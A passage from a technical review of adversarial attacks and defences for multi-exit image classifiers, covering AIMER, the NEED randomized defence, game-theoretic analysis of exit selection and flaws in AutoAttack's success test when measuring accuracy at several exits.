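The differences were even smaller for most networks with dynamic inference. In the table below, "best fixed" is the lowest of the accuracies under three attacks: the attack on the last exit, the average attack and the max-average attack. The VGG-16 was tested on SVHN and the other networks on CIFAR-10.

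| Network | PGD-100, best fixed | PGD-100, AIMER | AutoAttack, best fixed | AutoAttack, AIMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35.98% | 35.69% | 39.50% | 38.56% |
| MSDNet | 38.40% | 33.73% | 34.22% | 33.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.53% | 49.10% | 55.29% | 54.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 47.90% | 46.68% | 47.32% | 47.02% |
| L2W-DEN | 44.67% | 41.86% | 63.12% | 62.15% |
| RANet | 43.50% | 42.38% | 43.75% | 43.39% |

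Under AutoAttack, AIMER lowers accuracy by less than one point on all six networks. Under PGD-100, it lowers accuracy by between 0.3 points (VGG-16) and 4.7 points (MSDNet). Some AutoAttack figures are clearly too high, since L2W-DEN is 20 points less accurate under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. The PGD-100 figures are therefore often more reliable.

A tester who runs all three fixed attacks and keeps the lowest accuracy will usually come close to AIMER's result on a dynamic network, but running only one may not be enough. On MSDNet, for example, the max-average attack with PGD-100 left 43.72% of the pictures correctly classified, 10 percentage points more than AIMER did, although the same attack was the strongest of the three on ViT-B/16.

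The results were similar with LAFIT, an attack that also uses the network's intermediate features. AIMER lowered accuracy from 57.20% to 45.27% on the ResNet-18 that always uses exit 3, but only from 42.91% to 42.89% on MSDNet and from 50.36% to 50.01% on ViT-B/16.

### A game with two exits

A network that always uses the same exit gives the attacker an easy target. If it draws its exit at random after the attacker has finalized the picture, the attacker will sometimes guess wrong. The following made-up network has two exits, and the attacker can target either one:

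| Target of the attack | Accuracy at exit 1 | Accuracy at exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exit 2 | 70% | 45% |

If the network always uses the same exit, the attacker targets that exit and leaves 45% of the pictures correct. Now let the network use exit 1 with probability p. Its expected accuracy is

- 45p + 65(1 − p) = 65 − 20p if the attacker targets exit 1, and
- 70p + 45(1 − p) = 45 + 25p if the attacker targets exit 2.

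The attacker will choose the attack that leaves the lower accuracy. As p rises, one accuracy falls and the other rises, so the network does best where they are equal, at p = 4/9. Both attacks then leave an accuracy of 56.1%. By the same calculation, the attacker does best by targeting exit 1 with probability 5/9, which leaves 56.1% whichever exit the network uses. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

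The guarantee of 56.1% holds only against the attacks in the table. Suppose that an attack on both exits together leaves 50% accuracy at each. Accuracy under this attack would be 50% for every p, so the guarantee would fall to 50%. Any p between 0.20 and 0.75, including 4/9, would achieve it. Randomizing would then add 5 points instead of 11.

NEED, or "Nash equilibrium enhanced defense", applies this idea to all groups of exits. Let Mᵢⱼ be the accuracy when the attacker targets group i and the network answers from group j, and let sⱼ be the probability of answering from group j. NEED finds the probabilities by solving a linear program:

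maximise u, subject to Σⱼ Mᵢⱼsⱼ ≥ u for every i, Σⱼ sⱼ = 1 and sⱼ ≥ 0.

The solution u is the accuracy the network is guaranteed against every attack in the matrix. For each picture, the network draws a group of exits with these probabilities and answers from the group's mean logits. If the group includes the last exit, the whole network has to run even for an easy picture, so NEED loses some of the computation that early exits save.

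### How much NEED adds

Xu and colleagues combined NEED with four versions of adversarial training: the standard version, which uses PGD (PGD-AT), and three later variants (TRADES, MART and FAT) that aim for a better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The table compares a single-exit VGG-16 with a five-exit version that uses NEED, on CIFAR-10. EoT-PGD-20 is a version of PGD for randomized networks.

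| Training | PGD-100, single-exit / NEED | EoT-PGD-20, single-exit / NEED | AutoAttack, single-exit / NEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.13% / 47.03% | 46.43% / 46.63% | 43.09% / 46.07% |
| TRADES | 45.48% / 45.87% | 45.83% / 45.92% | 42.06% / 47.77% |
| MART | 42.44% / 43.90% | 42.86% / 44.07% | 38.58% / 43.58% |
| FAT | 42.73% / 43.80% | 42.84% / 45.62% | 38.03% / 43.61% |

NEED adds 0.4 to 1.5 points under PGD-100, 0.1 to 2.8 under EoT-PGD-20 and 3.0 to 5.7 under AutoAttack. The abstract gives a maximum gain of 5.58 points, the AutoAttack result for FAT, but the gain for TRADES under the same attack is 5.71.

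Much of NEED's gain under AutoAttack seems to arise because the attack is weaker against NEED networks. Against the single-exit networks, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points more than PGD-100 did. Against the NEED networks, it lowered accuracy by at most one point more, and with TRADES training it left accuracy 1.9 points higher than PGD-100 did. NEED's lowest accuracy across the tested attacks is still at least 3 points above that of the single-exit network for every type of training, but this comparison is fair only if the attacks come about equally close to the true worst case on both networks.

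The comparison also combines three changes: adding exits, averaging several of them and drawing the group at random. A further test on CIFAR-10 separates some of these effects. Under AIMER with PGD-20, a single-exit WideResNet-34-10 was 43.78% accurate. A multi-exit version reached 49.37% with static inference and 50.78% with NEED, so most of the 7-point gain came before NEED was added. On ResNet-18, the accuracies were 49.82%, 50.65% and 52.77%, so NEED accounted for most of that smaller gain.

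Even the difference between static inference and NEED may not come from the random draw. On unattacked SVHN images, VGG-16 was 92.40% accurate with its main exit and 93.70% accurate with NEED. A random draw cannot be more accurate on average than the best group it draws from, so at least one group must be more accurate than the main exit on these images. Testing that group alone, with the attack aimed at it, would show how much the randomness adds.

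### An attack chosen for each picture

In Xu and colleagues' game, both sides fix their probabilities for the whole data set. A real attacker who can inspect the network could instead choose a different target for each picture. The totals in the two-exit example do not show how much that would help, but suppose that they come from these 100 pictures:

| Pictures | After the attack on exit 1 | After the attack on exit 2 |
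|---|---|---|
| 45 | Both exits right | Both exits right |
| 20 | Only exit 2 right | Only exit 1 right |
| 5 | Neither right | Only exit 1 right |
| 30 | Neither right | Neither right |

The attacker cannot fool either exit on the 45 pictures in the top row, and can always fool both exits on the 35 in the last two rows. On the other 20, the attacker can fool either exit but not both at once, and will target the one the network is more likely to use. Expected accuracy is therefore 45 + 20 · min(p, 1 − p). With p = 4/9 this is 53.9%, about 2 points less than the accuracy calculated from the game. The best choice is now p = 1/2, which gives 55%.

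This is no accident of the numbers. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* contains a proof that, against an attacker who treats each picture separately, the best mix of two classifiers is always half and half, or one of them alone. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which the attacker can fool each classifier, and let ρ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but never both with the same altered picture. Mixing helps exactly when

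ρ > |η₁ − η₂|,

and the lowest possible error rate is then (η₁ + η₂ − ρ)/2. In the example η₁ = η₂ = 55% and ρ = 20%, so the error rate is 45%.

A joint attack reduces ρ. Suppose it fools both exits on 15 of the 20 pictures and neither exit on the other 5, which again gives 50% accuracy at each exit. An attacker who can choose among all three attacks for each picture then reduces accuracy to 45 + 5/2 = 47.5%, compared with 50% when the same attack must be used on every picture.

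Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended this to any number of classifiers. For each picture, they take the probability that an attacker could fool the randomly drawn classifier knowing which one it was, and subtract the highest probability of fooling it with a single altered picture chosen before the draw. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing the other's choice. The error rate of a random mix under attack equals the average error rate of its members minus the average gap. If, for every picture, one altered version fools all the vulnerable exits, the gap is zero and the mix is no better than its best exit.

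In a multi-exit network, the benefit of choosing an exit at random depends on attacks transferring poorly between exits of similar robustness. Attacks often transfer between neighbouring exits, while one of two distant exits may be much weaker than the other.

A defender can also choose the probabilities to account for per-picture attacks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* describes an algorithm that starts with equal probabilities and attacks each training picture given the current mix. It records how often each classifier fails, shifts probability away from those that fail most, and repeats. Because the expected error rate is a convex function of the probabilities, this approaches the best mix if the attack finds the worst change for each picture. The same algorithm could set the probabilities for exits.

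### Earlier claims for randomized ensembles

Earlier evaluations have overestimated the robustness of randomized classifiers. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters* that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to the randomness, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

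Dbouk and Shanbhag overturned this result with ARC, an attack they designed to target one network at a time. They trained pairs of networks with Pinot and colleagues' method, using five architectures on CIFAR-10 and two ways of measuring the size of a change to the input. In all ten cases, the pair looked more robust than a single adversarially trained network under PGD but was less robust under ARC. On ImageNet, the pair's accuracy was 35.92% under PGD and 19.54% under ARC, compared with 24.33% for the single network.

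The second network in each pair had trained only on pictures altered to fool the first, and had little protection against attacks aimed at itself. The pairs used the first network about 90% of the time. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied this share for a pair of ResNet-20 networks and attacked with ARC, accuracy was highest when the pair always used the first network. The condition ρ > |η₁ − η₂| explains why. If the attacker can fool the second network on every picture, ρ must exceed the share of pictures on which the first is robust, and high transfer makes that unlikely.

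Better training can give a real gain in robustness. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* introduces BARRE, which trains each new network on pictures altered to fool the whole ensemble, including the new network. Four ResNet-18 networks trained this way reached 52.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, compared with 48.72% for one network. Four networks adversarially trained separately, from different random starts, reached 51.43%, so BARRE's training added only 0.7 points. A deterministic ensemble that averaged four networks reached 52.15% but needed four times as much computation per picture.

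Such gains are possible in theory, but their limits depend on the number of classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, every randomized ensemble can be matched or beaten in robustness by some deterministic weighted vote of its members. If M exits are equally likely to be used, the defender needs to compare only M voting rules, which differ in how many exits must choose a class before the network returns it.

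With more than two classes, randomizing can beat every deterministic classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely inputs from five classes, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbouring inputs to a common point, where the classifier cannot tell which of them it has received. The probabilities of classifying two neighbours correctly under attack can therefore add up to at most 1. A deterministic classifier cannot protect two neighbours, so it protects at most two of the five inputs, for an accuracy of 40%. A randomized classifier can classify each input correctly with probability 1/2, for an accuracy of 50%. On other constructed data, the advantage comes close to 50 percentage points. These results concern the best possible classifiers. They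 show that the number of classes in CIFAR-10 does not rule out a benefit from randomizing, but they do not predict a benefit for the exits of a trained network.

### Averaging over the draw

The usual way to attack a randomized network is expectation over transformation (EoT). At each step, the attacker makes several random draws and averages the resulting gradients, so that the change to the input works for many draws. EoT seems to make AIMER unnecessary, and Xu and colleagues reply to that objection in their supplement.

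They compared the two methods on a dynamic ResNet-18 with four exits. EoT reduced the network's accuracy to 50.93% with one draw per step, 45.79% with ten and 45.12% with twenty. AIMER reduced it to 45.22%. With twenty draws, EoT was about as strong as AIMER, but it took 78 milliseconds per picture, compared with 4 for AIMER. AIMER also needs time to estimate the payoff matrix, but only once per network. Their main paper gives 51.30%, rather than 45.22%, for a dynamic ResNet-18 under AIMER with the same algorithm and data, so the two tests presumably used different training or exit rules.

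The amount of computation EoT needs is a weaker objection when there are few exits. One pass through the whole network gives the logits of every exit, so for random inference the attacker can calculate the expected loss exactly by weighting each group's loss by its probability. This takes one pass per step instead of twenty. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that exact calculation is also possible for randomized ensembles.

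However, more accurate averaging does not solve the problem that Dbouk and Shanbhag found with the expected loss itself. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already reported that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also shows that finding the best attack is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, even for linear classifiers. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) contains a similar result for attacks on a random mix of classifiers.

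With only four exits, a tester can avoid much of this difficulty by running all 15 partial attacks on each picture and keeping the one that makes a right answer least likely. At about 4 milliseconds per attack, this would take about 60 milliseconds per picture, less than EoT with twenty draws. Xu and colleagues did not test NEED with this kind of search or with ARC, so its gains of about a point under PGD-100 could shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

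The choice of attack also matters for other randomized networks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports tests of a randomized ensemble of diverse networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. PGD left the networks 47% accurate on average when it attacked them one at a time, but left the randomized ensemble 67% accurate when it did not average over the random draw. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 42%. It also has a slower setting designed for randomized networks, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan used for their hardest tests. A score for a network that draws its exits at random should come from that setting.

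### A hidden draw and a single attempt

A random draw protects the network only while the attacker cannot predict it. If the attacker could, for example because of a weak random number generator, the two-exit network would be back at 45%.

Xu and colleagues treat accuracy as the sum of the network's intrinsic robustness and an extra amount from mismatch. The extra amount is only a measurement error for a network that always uses exit 3, because any informed attacker can remove it, but some of it is real protection for a network with a hidden draw. In their supplement, they concede that the two amounts usually cannot be separated completely, and they leave open whether mismatch is good or bad.

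An attacker who can try again removes most of this protection. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomized defences are less secure in use than deterministic ones for this reason. In the example with 100 pictures and p = 1/2, the network's expected accuracy is 55% against one attempt. If the network makes a new draw each time, an attacker who submits the same altered picture five times has a 1/32 chance of failing on each of the 20 contested pictures. The network's expected accuracy then falls to about 45.6%, barely more than the 45% it would get by always using one exit.

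If the attacker has unlimited attempts, a picture is safe only if they cannot fool any exit the network might pick at random. The network would then do at least as well by always using its most robust exit. Expected accuracy is therefore a suitable measure if the attacker has one attempt per picture, or if the damage from an attack depends on how often it succeeds. For a login system that allows many attempts, a tester should measure the probability that at least one succeeds.

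Lucas and colleagues recommend that defences against white-box attackers avoid randomness where possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to test. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes one way to remove it, which is to make a fixed set of random draws in advance and always return the majority vote over them. With enough draws, the resulting classifier's loss under attack is very likely to stay close to that of the randomized version. A multi-exit network would use a fixed vote among groups of exits, with the more probable groups getting more votes. Repeated attempts with the same picture would then give the same answer, and a tester could attack the vote directly.

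## Why can a stronger attack algorithm report a higher accuracy?

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four of its attacks fail, so it should leave a network less accurate than PGD does. Multi-exit networks are sometimes more accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Ham and colleagues measured an average accuracy across exits of 22.82% for the NEO-KD network under 100-step PGD, but 39.35% under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues measured 41.86% under 100-step PGD and 62.15% under AutoAttack for L2W-DEN, a multi-exit network for CIFAR-10.

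The higher figures cannot be the true accuracies, because PGD fooled the network on more images under the same perturbation limit. The likely cause is AutoAttack's test for whether an attack has succeeded, which suits a network with one prediction but can give the wrong result when there are several.

### How AutoAttack keeps score

AutoAttack runs these four attacks in a fixed order:

- APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when too few of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best picture so far.
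- APGD-T uses the same procedure to push the picture towards one wrong class at a time, and tries nine classes. Its loss depends on differences between logits, divided by their spread, so the gradient does not vanish when the network is very confident.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and may query the network 5,000 times per picture.

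The first two attacks are at least as sophisticated as PGD, and the other two can only add successes. The program combines them as follows:

1. Classify the original pictures and set aside those that the network already gets wrong.
2. Run the first attack on the rest.
3. Apply a success test to each altered picture. If the network's answer is wrong, save the altered picture.
4. Pass only the surviving pictures to the next attack.
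5. After the last attack, return the saved pictures, along with the unaltered original of every survivor.

AutoAttack therefore produces both a score, which is the share of pictures that survive, and a set of pictures, in which the survivors are unaltered. A single-output network's accuracy on this set equals the score, because the network gets every picture saved as a successful attack wrong and every survivor right.

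They can disagree when the tester measures accuracy on the returned pictures at an exit that the success test did not check. The result then includes answers to unaltered pictures. PGD does not have this problem because it has no success test and always returns the picture from its last step.

Torchattacks, a library of attack programs that both studies drew on, handles APGD in the same way. It starts with a copy of each original image and overwrites the copy only if the attack fools the network. Within a run, it continues after the first success and keeps the latest version that worked. If the user allows several runs from different starting points, later runs skip the images on which the attack has already succeeded.

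### Six exits fooled out of seven

Ham and colleagues adapted AutoAttack by averaging the loss over all exits or, for FAB, the gradient. They also changed the success test so that an altered picture counts as adversarial only if every exit misclassifies it.

Suppose a seven-exit network classifies a picture correctly at every exit. APGD finds an altered version that fools exits 1 to 6 but not exit 7. This version fails the success test, as do those from the other three attacks, so AutoAttack returns the original picture, which all seven exits classify correctly. PGD would have returned the altered picture, which only exit 7 classifies correctly.

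In this made-up test with ten pictures, all seven exits are right before the attack:

| Number of pictures | Exits right after PGD | Exits right on the picture AutoAttack returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 4 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

AutoAttack does better on the success test, since it fools every exit on four pictures and PGD does so on only three. But the exit average is 27% after PGD (19 right answers out of 70) and 60% after AutoAttack (42 out of 70). The difference comes from the four pictures in the third row.

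Ham and colleagues do not describe which version of a picture they used when the success test failed, so it is an inference that this happened in their experiment. If it did, the accuracy at exit r would be

A(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − Fᵢ) · oᵢᵣ,

where N is the number of pictures, Fᵢ is 1 if AutoAttack fooled every exit on picture i, and oᵢᵣ is 1 if exit r classifies the original correctly. In other words, A(r) would be the share of pictures that exit r gets right without an attack and on which at least one exit held out. It would not measure how well exit r withstands an attack.

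Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually rises with depth, so the formula implies that the AutoAttack figures should tend to rise too, even if the PGD figures do not. These are the published accuracies, in per cent. CW is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses differences between logits.

| Exit | Plain, PGD-100 | Plain, CW | Plain, AutoAttack | NEO-KD, PGD-100 | NEO-KD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
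| 1 | 16.82 | 35.31 | 31.32 | 20.38 | 31.56 |
| 2 | 17.24 | 35.72 | 34.24 | 21.29 | 34.55 |
| 3 | 19.03 | 36.47 | 37.27 | 23.22 | 38.20 |
| 4 | 19.41 | 36.85 | 39.67 | 24.38 | 40.60 |
| 5 | 18.97 | 37.20 | 41.20 | 24.44 | 43.48 |
| 6 | 17.90 | 37.19 | 41.73 | 23.82 | 44.03 |
| 7 | 16.96 | 36.68 | 40.45 | 22.21 | 43.01 |
| Exit average | 18.05 | 36.49 | 37.98 | 22.82 | 39.35 |

Under AutoAttack, accuracy rises by 10.4 points from exit 1 to exit 6 with plain adversarial training and by 12.5 points with NEO-KD. Under PGD-100, the lowest and highest exit accuracies differ by only 2.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. Ham and colleagues do not report accuracy without an attack for CIFAR-100, but on Tiny-ImageNet the plain network's rises from 43.1% at the first exit to 50.7% at the last.

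The CW figures fit this explanation less well. Ham and colleagues used the same success test for CW, but the plain network's accuracy under that attack hardly changes with depth. This is consistent with the formula if CW succeeded mostly on pictures that only the later exits had classified correctly before the attack, but nothing in the table shows that it did.

A smaller attack budget is a less likely explanation. Ham and colleagues used a limit of 0.03 for every algorithm in this comparison, slightly below the usual 8/255. Most of their attacks ran for 50 steps, but the number of steps matters little here. In their main results, PGD left the NEO-KD network at 22.88% accuracy after 50 steps and 22.82% after 100. AutoAttack's figure is 16.5 points higher.

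Ham and colleagues' explanation is that CW and AutoAttack were designed for networks with one exit, and that the adapted versions are relatively weak. This is consistent with a faulty success test, but they do not identify one. FAB may have a further difficulty because it uses the gradient to estimate where the answer will change. An averaged gradient may lead it to a point where the exits are wrong on average but some are still right, which would fail the success test.

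The comparison also appears to contain two errors. The preprint lists the same seven accuracies for NEO-KD under CW as under AutoAttack. They rise with depth, like the plain network's accuracies under AutoAttack, so the CW row was probably copied from the AutoAttack row, which would mean NEO-KD's real accuracy under CW is missing. The appendix also describes the networks in this test as trained against average attacks. A NEO-KD network trained that way scored only 15.63% under the average attack, so the 22.82% almost certainly belongs to the network trained against max-average attacks.

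The choice of algorithm also affects the comparison between the two training methods. NEO-KD's lead over plain training is 4.8 points under PGD-100 and 1.4 points under AutoAttack. At exit 1, the lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.2. If the formula is right, the AutoAttack figures partly reflect accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the smaller lead is weak evidence about robustness.

### A test with a known answer exit

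Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18 that always answers from exit 3 provides a useful comparison, because the same attack programs targeted different exits of the same network. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for accuracy at exit 3:

| Target of the attack | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 75.44% | 80.15% | +4.71 |
| Exit 2 | 65.41% | 74.28% | +8.87 |
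| Exit 3 | 43.24% | 42.41% | −0.83 |
| Exit 4 | 54.12% | 59.34% | +5.22 |
| All exits | 50.51% | 56.49% | +5.98 |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD-100 only when it targets exit 3. The adapted program is therefore unlikely to be bad at raising a loss in general, since it would then have done badly against exit 3 too.

AutoAttack would produce this pattern if it checked for success only at the targeted exit. When it targets exit 1 and fails there, it returns the original image, which exit 3 usually classifies correctly. PGD instead returns an altered image, which may still cause an error at exit 3. When AutoAttack succeeds at exit 1, it does not run its next attack on that image, even if exit 3 still classifies it correctly. Both problems disappear when the target is exit 3, because the success test then checks the same output that the tester measures.

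When the target was exit 1, even FGSM, which takes a single step, reduced accuracy at exit 3 more than AutoAttack did. It left exit 3 at 75.04%, about 5 points below AutoAttack's figure and slightly below that of PGD-100. Using a stronger attack on exit 1 evidently did not help it transfer to exit 3.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the black-box parts of AutoAttack fail to generalise to exits that the attacker did not target, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Square, a black-box attack, runs last and only on the pictures for which the other attacks failed. If the success test checks the same answer that the tester measures, a weak final attack adds few successes but cannot undo earlier ones. It can make AutoAttack's result worse than PGD's only if the test checks a different answer. Square may then find a version of a picture that the targeted exit gets wrong but the exit in use gets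 right.

Xu and colleagues do not state which success test they used, and their results for dynamic inference are mixed. The table below shows accuracy under AutoAttack minus accuracy under PGD-100, in percentage points, so a positive number means AutoAttack was weaker.

| Network | Attack on the last exit | Average attack | Max-average attack | AIMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2W-DEN | +13.8 | +20.4 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
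| ViT-B/16 | +9.8 | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.9 |
| VGG-16 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| RANet | 0.0 | +10.2 | −5.8 | +1.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −6.4 | +0.3 |
| MSDNet | −3.6 | −3.3 | −9.5 | −0.1 |

AutoAttack was weaker under all four attacks on three of the networks, and stronger under all four on MSDNet. A mismatch between the answer checked by the attack's success test and the answer used to measure accuracy can explain why AutoAttack looks weaker, but it does not predict which networks will show the effect. If the success test had checked the answer the exit rule returned, a 20-point reversal on L2W-DEN would be hard to explain without another fault, such as poor gradients.

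### Success tests on a network that draws its exits at random

When a network chooses its exit at random, the success test can accept a picture that fools the network only some of the time, even if the test checks the right kind of answer. Suppose a network answers from exit 2 or exit 3 with equal probability, and an altered picture fools only exit 2. If the network uses exit 2 during the test, AutoAttack saves the picture and stops working on it. When the tester later runs the network on the saved picture, it uses exit 3 half of the time and answers correctly. Further attacks might have found a version that fooled both exits.

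Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high accuracy under AutoAttack of NEED, their defence that picks a random group of exits. They suspect that the decision-based part of AutoAttack produces unstable adversarial images, which no longer work when the network uses another group of exits.

Their results for a ResNet-18 on SVHN fit this account. They tested four kinds of adversarial training, with and without NEED, and AutoAttack left lower accuracy than PGD-100 in all eight cases. NEED reduced AutoAttack's advantage every time:

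| Training | AutoAttack's advantage, single-exit | AutoAttack's advantage, with NEED |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 19.2 points | 16.4 points |
| TRADES | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| MART | 6.7 points | 5.0 points |
| FAT | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |

A random draw can weaken AutoAttack without making it weaker than PGD, so a tester who checks only whether AutoAttack reports a higher accuracy than PGD would miss the problem. AutoAttack's setting for randomized networks reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over 20 draws per step. But the test of whether an attack succeeded should also use more than one draw or, where there are few exits, the exact probability of a correct answer.

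### How to repair the test

The success test has to check the answer whose accuracy the tester will report. For the accuracy of each exit under an attack on that exit, the procedure is simple:

1. Wrap the network so that it outputs only the logits of exit r.
2. Run AutoAttack on this wrapped network, with its ordinary success test.
3. Record, picture by picture, whether exit r survived.
4. Repeat for every exit.

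The tester should also keep every altered version of a picture and test all the exits on it. An attack on exit 2 may fool exit 3 on a picture where the direct attack on exit 3 failed. Exit 3 then gets credit for a picture only if it classifies all the versions correctly, so its accuracy is a per-example worst case. If Ham and colleagues had added the PGD-100 pictures to such a set, the exit average for NEO-KD could not have exceeded 22.82%.

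To measure system accuracy, attacks can still raise the loss of one exit or a group of exits, because those losses have useful gradients. But an attack should count as successful only if the network, using its real exit rule, returns a wrong answer for the altered picture. A picture altered to fool exit 3 then counts as a success if it makes the network return a wrong answer at exit 1.

Reporting the accuracy at each exit under one shared attack requires a different change. Every exit must receive the same altered picture, so running the attack separately for each exit would measure something else. Instead, the attack could count the fooled exits at every step and keep the version with the highest count. In the seven-exit example, it would return the version that fools six exits, which would count as six wrong answers and one right one.

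Torchattacks has a simpler fix. Its APGD program has an option, which the standard call leaves off, to return the version with the highest loss whether or not it fooled the network. Turning it on would stop the program from returning unaltered originals. It would not solve the average attack's other problem, that a higher mean loss does not always mean more wrong answers.

Testers who use Torchattacks should also set the number of steps themselves. Its APGD takes 10 steps by default, while AutoAttack's standard version takes 100.

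Running AutoAttack once per exit is practical for small networks. Xu and colleagues measured about 0.55 seconds per picture for AutoAttack on one group of exits of their ResNet-18. At that rate, four runs on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take about six hours on the same graphics processor.

### When the gradients mislead the attack

Even with a correct success test, an attack can miss adversarial examples if the gradients point the wrong way. This problem is called gradient masking. The defence makes adversarial examples harder to find using gradients, but the examples still exist. One such defence is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which combines classifiers at many layers.

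The defence returns one combined answer, which AutoAttack's success test can check directly. It scored well under AutoAttack, but attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed for it lowered its accuracy far below that score.

Their main change was to compute gradients through a simple mean of the layers instead of CrossMax, while still testing each altered picture on the complete defence.

The same approach suits multi-exit networks. An attacker can replace any awkward rule for combining or choosing exits with a smoother function, as long as they test success with the real rule. The smoother function only has to lead to images that fool the network, so it doesn't have to copy the rule exactly.

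### Signs of a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a faulty attack. Some work well for multi-exit networks, but an attack with a faulty success test can still pass others.

An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than one with a single step. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for L2W-DEN. With the target chosen by AIMER, its accuracy was 51.48% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 62.15% under AutoAttack, which takes many. A tester who saw only the AutoAttack figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

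Accuracy should fall as the perturbation limit grows, and should reach zero when the limit is large enough to turn any picture into any other. Checking for this reveals many cases of gradient masking, but would probably miss the all-exits problem. With a very large limit, the attack can fool every exit on every picture, so every attacked picture passes the success test and the program never returns an original. Accuracy then reaches zero, even though the figures at the usual limit are too high.

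Adding steps and random starting points should eventually stop changing the measured accuracy. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not converged. If accuracy stays high, the tester still needs to try another loss or target, because a longer attack on the wrong exit may not lower it.

An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square, should rarely succeed where gradient attacks such as APGD fail. If Square succeeds on many pictures that withstood APGD, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack now checks for this automatically. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, AutoAttack's developers added checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may not be suitable or sufficient. The program also checks for random outputs and for networks that run an optimisation while classifying. But it cannot detect whether the tester will later measure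 accuracy at a different exit.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, restricts what it accepts. According to Ecosyste.ms, a defence must generally have non-zero gradients, must not use randomness when classifying, and must not contain an optimisation loop. NEED breaks the rule against randomness. A network with fixed confidence thresholds can meet all three requirements, so acceptance would not guarantee that the attack targeted the right exits. RobustBench also welcomes attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack has raised a warning.

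Switching off parts of an attack can help to locate a fault. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues studied what each component of AutoAttack contributes on four robust models. A tester could record a multi-exit network's accuracy at every exit after each of AutoAttack's four attacks. If the success test checks the right answer, accuracy can only fall or stay the same from one attack to the next.

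Two further checks take almost no extra computation. The first is to list the returned pictures that are identical to their originals and count how many of them each exit classifies correctly. If exit 3's correct answers include thousands of unaltered pictures, the tester should attack exit 3 directly. The second is to compare PGD and AutoAttack picture by picture. If PGD turned a picture into an adversarial example and AutoAttack reported it as safe, AutoAttack's result is wrong, and looking at a few such pictures should show whether the success test, the target or the gradient caused the error.

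## What if the attack changes which exit is used, or how much computation is spent?

A network that chooses its exit by confidence can return a wrong answer even when most of its exits are right. The three-exit network from the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.90, normally answers "cat" at exit 2. One altered version of the picture might make exit 1 answer "dog" with confidence 0.92. The network stops there, although exits 2 and 3 would both have answered "cat". Another version might lower exit 2's probability for "cat" from 0.93 to 0.85. Exit 2 is still right, but the picture now goes on to exit 3, where the attack produces a wrong answer.

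Accuracy at fixed exits doesn't reveal either failure because it depends only on the network's answers, not its confidence. Random inference, which Xu and colleagues used as a stand-in for dynamic inference, doesn't reveal them either, because it chooses the exit without regard to the picture. Changing the exit also changes how much computation the network uses, and some attackers care only about that.

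### One search for each exit

Let ŷₖ(x′) be the answer of exit k on an altered picture x′, cₖ(x′) its confidence, τₖ its threshold and y the correct class. The network returns a wrong answer from exit k exactly when

ŷₖ(x′) ≠ y, cₖ(x′) ≥ τₖ, and cⱼ(x′) < τⱼ for every j < k.

For each exit, the full attack searches the permitted versions of a picture for one that meets these conditions. The last exit has no threshold to pass, so the middle condition doesn't apply there. A picture counts as correct only if every search fails. If the searches were perfect, this would give the system's true accuracy under attack, because any wrong answer must come from one of the exits, and the search for that exit would find it. A three-exit network needs three searches, while AIMER would try seven groups of exits.

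The last search depends on what the network does when no exit is confident. The network in the example returns the final exit's answer. Kaya and colleagues' network instead returns the most confident answer among all exits. Against that network, the attacker has to keep every exit below its threshold and make the most confident one wrong.

### Replacing the hard threshold

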